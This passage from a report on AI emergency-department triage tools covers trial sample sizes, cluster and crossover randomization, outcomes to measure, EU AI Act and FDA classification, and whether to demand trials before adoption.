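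n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.167 + 0.140) / 0.043² ≈ 1,300

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two undertriage rates. At a prevalence of 2%, finding 1,300 such patients takes about 65,000 visits per arm, or 130,000 in all.

The Yale figure may overstate the tool's effect, since the season and the end of the pandemic could explain part of the improvement. If the real effect is half as large, the trial needs about 5,400 critical-care patients per arm, or more than 270,000 visits.

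### Why patients in one queue make poor trial arms

These numbers apply to trials that randomize individual patients, which is the wrong design for triage because both arms would share a queue, as they did in Istanbul.

The earlier queue model, with a doctor who is busy 90% of the time, shows how misleading this can be. Suppose nurses call one patient in nine urgent, and a useless tool calls one in three urgent, choosing the extra ones at random. Researchers toss a coin to decide whether the nurses or the tool will triage each patient, and all the patients join the same queue. Urgent patients wait 7.5 minutes and the rest wait 75, so the average wait is 52.5 minutes in the tool's arm and 67.5 in the nurses' arm. The tool appears to cut the average wait by 15 minutes, but if the department used it for everyone, the average would be 60 minutes, the same as without it.

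Nurses are a second problem. Someone who sees the score for every other patient will learn from it and triage the remaining patients differently.

Randomizing whole hospitals avoids both problems but costs a great deal of statistical power, because patients at the same hospital resemble each other. The required number of patients rises by this factor:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of critical-care patients per hospital and ρ measures how alike patients in the same hospital are. Undertriage varied threefold between the Kaiser departments, so suppose hospitals' true rates typically differ from the average by five percentage points. That makes ρ about 0.016. A hospital with 200 visits a day treats 672 critical-care patients in 24 weeks, so the factor is almost 12, and the trial needs more than 20 hospitals in each arm. Running the trial longer barely helps, because the extra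 patients come from the same hospitals.

A better design has each hospital switch between using the tool and not using it, in four-week blocks and in random order. Each hospital then serves as its own comparison, and most of the difference between hospitals cancels out. The factor becomes:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ − m × η

Now m is the number of critical-care patients per block (112), and η is the similarity between patients at the same hospital in different blocks. If η is 0.014, the factor is only 1.2, and 15 blocks with the tool and 15 without would be enough. Five hospitals could complete these in 24 weeks. Twelve would be safer, because five hospitals represent the rest of the country poorly and the value of η is a guess. If each of the twelve ran two blocks with the tool and two without, the trial would take 16 weeks.

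Patients who arrive just before the tool is switched on or off are still in the queue afterwards, so researchers should leave out the first day of each block. Nurses may also remember what the tool taught them after it is switched off, which would make its effect look smaller. If a hospital can't take the tool away again, researchers can randomize the order in which hospitals start using it. They then need to adjust carefully for the season, because more hospitals have the tool later in the trial.

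### What the trial should measure

Undertriage of critical-care patients is a convenient main outcome because it is fairly common and every hospital records it. However, the tool can change who counts as a critical-care patient. In 10,000 visits with 200 such patients, the hoped-for improvement would move about nine of them to a more urgent level. If prompt care kept all nine out of intensive care, they would drop out of the count and measured undertriage would be 17.7% instead of 16.9%, which is a tolerable error. But a correct level helps the patient only if treatment follows, so the trial needs other outcomes too.

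Time to treatment is the most direct measure. The three conditions in the Kaiser study (bleeding around the brain, a torn aorta and a major heart attack) are too rare to use alone, since 65,000 visits would include only about 73 cases. Researchers could add antibiotics for sepsis, sugar for low blood sugar and the other urgent treatments that the Swedish panel accepted. They should identify patients by final diagnosis, so that they also count patients, such as those with a stroke, who were treated too late or not at all.

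Death is the most important outcome and the hardest to study. If 1% of patients die within 30 days, a trial would need about 148,000 visits per arm to detect a fall to 0.9%, before allowing for clustering. A year-long trial at twelve hospitals would include about 438,000 visits per arm, which might be enough even after allowing for clustering.

The trial also has to follow patients whom the tool moves to a less urgent level, because nobody did so at Yale. Researchers could count returns within 72 hours that end in admission, and deaths within seven days of going home. If a third of an arm's 65,000 patients are at level 4 or 5 and 40 in 100,000 of them die soon after discharge, the arm would have about nine deaths, and the trial could easily fail to detect a doubling. Clinicians should therefore review each death without knowing whether the tool was in use.

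If the trial wrongly favours the tool, unflagged patients are the ones harmed. The trial should therefore report the full distribution of their waits, including the longest 5%, because an average can hide a few nine-hour waits. It should also report how many of them leave before seeing a clinician.

Researchers should report the main results by age, sex, race and need for an interpreter. Few trials can prove that a tool works differently in two groups, because detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes about four times as many patients as detecting the overall effect itself. Publishing the estimates with their uncertainty would still let researchers combine them in later studies. Researchers should also run a separate trial in children.

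### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explains what that covers in a section on emergency services. The Commission's examples include software that ranks emergency department patients without any clinical assessment, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026). Appointment systems and tools that transcribe emergency calls are not covered. Having a nurse review the output doesn't change the classification, because human oversight is one of the duties that come with being classified as high-risk. The draft is not binding and was open for comment until 23 July 2026.

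Those duties don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it requires systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes triage, to comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in products such as medical devices to comply from 2 August 2028.

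A triage tool can fall under both routes. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* quotes the Commission's view that triage systems may also be medical devices if they meet the definition in the Medical Devices Regulation. Osborne Clarke explains that the two routes then run in parallel, so the maker presumably can't wait for the 2028 date. The tool would need technical documentation, data governance, human oversight and registration under the AI Act, as well as the clinical evidence that device law already requires. An outside body also has to check compliance for all but the lowest-risk devices.

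The device industry wanted a single process. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe complains that industrial AI received an exemption from the Act's high-risk rules but medical devices did not. Two sets of paperwork for the same software do seem wasteful where they overlap.

Osborne Clarke warns that an organization that changes the purpose of an AI tool may take on the developer's obligations. This could apply to a hospital that set up a general-purpose chatbot to assign triage levels. Neither law requires a randomized trial.

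### The FDA and time-critical decisions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from that category, on four conditions. The software must not analyse images or signals, and it must work from ordinary medical information. It must support a professional's judgement without directing it, and the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

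The FDA issued its current policy, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, on 29 January 2026. Acuity scores seem to meet the first two conditions, since the FDA doesn't generally treat vital signs taken once at a visit as a signal pattern. A single recommended level might not meet the third, but the agency doesn't intend to enforce the rules against software with one output if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

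The FDA considers that software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails the remaining criterion, the fourth, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. It adds that urgency makes automation bias worse. Its examples of regulated devices include software that detects possible sepsis or stroke and alerts staff. In the example closest to triage, software that assigns patients with chronic back pain to a care pathway can escape enforcement, but the same software for back pain after an injury can't, because those patients may need immediate treatment.

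On that reasoning, a score that determines who gets the next bed looks like a device. Against that, the nurse has just collected most of the inputs and can read the explanation in seconds, and choosing between levels 4 and 5 is hardly critical. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a transcript of a public meeting in March, an official explained that an acute-care setting alone doesn't make software a device, and that it depends on whether staff have time to consider the basis of the advice. The FDA's examples don't include an emergency acuity score, so it remains unclear whether one would count as a device.

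The makers' public statements also leave the question open. Radiometer's *Study finds that new AI-enabled tool, TriageGO, is associated with improved triage* (2025) describes the product as decision support available only in the US, says the clinician is responsible for the final triage level, and mentions no FDA clearance. Another company page, Radiometer's *Clinical intelligence to support Acute and Critical Care Clinicians*, calls an intensive care product "FDA-cleared" but doesn't use the term for TriageGO. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the company treats TriageGO as exempt.

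Mednition announced in 2023 that the FDA had given a breakthrough designation to KATE Sepsis, a module separate from KATE's acuity module. The designation speeds up the FDA's review of a promising device but does not permit its sale. The announcement leaves the acuity module's regulatory status unclear.

Clearance wouldn't necessarily answer a hospital's main question, which is whether patients do better when the product is used. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency cleared a sepsis-flagging product from Bayesian Health on 30 April 2026, almost 14 months after receiving the application. The agency decided only that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

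### Whether to demand trials first

Ashour and colleagues want prospective tests at several hospitals, checks of workflow and fairness, and an economic evaluation before routine use. The history of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals adopted before anyone had tested it independently, supports their view. Trials are also much easier to run before a tool becomes part of normal care, because few hospitals will agree to switch it off once they have paid for it and trained their staff.

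The argument against waiting is that triage already fails many patients, including about a third of those at Kaiser who needed a critical intervention. Hospitals did not have to wait for a randomized trial showing that the ESI saves lives before they adopted it, and it would be odd to require more evidence for an alternative when the existing method is flawed.

The risks can be roughly compared for a department with 73,000 visits a year, which would have about 1,460 critical-care patients. If TriageGO caused the whole improvement at Yale New Haven, a similar improvement here would move about 63 of these patients up to level 1 or 2 each year. Based on the eight-minute average delay at Kaiser, most of the 63 would gain little, though a few might gain a great deal. Based on the range of estimates for Yale, the same department would also see between 3,600 and 8,400 patients a year move down.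 If one in 1,000 of those moved down came to serious harm as a result, four to eight people would be harmed each year, and the Yale study could not have detected harm at that rate. With the present evidence, nobody can be sure that the benefit is larger than the harm.

The uncertainty is a good reason to run a trial but a weak reason for a long ban. In the 16-week design with twelve hospitals, each hospital would have the tool half the time. If the tool works as well as hoped, each hospital would, in the weeks without it, leave about ten critical-care patients at too low a triage level whom the tool would have moved up. That harm is real, but it is small compared with that of spending years using a tool that might be harmful or refusing one that helps.

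Hospital groups that have already decided to buy a score can avoid most of that cost. They rarely install software everywhere on the same day, so they could randomize the order in which their departments receive it and publish the results. Until those results are available, it would be sensible to let the score raise a patient's priority after a successful silent trial, but to let it lower priority only in departments taking part in the study.
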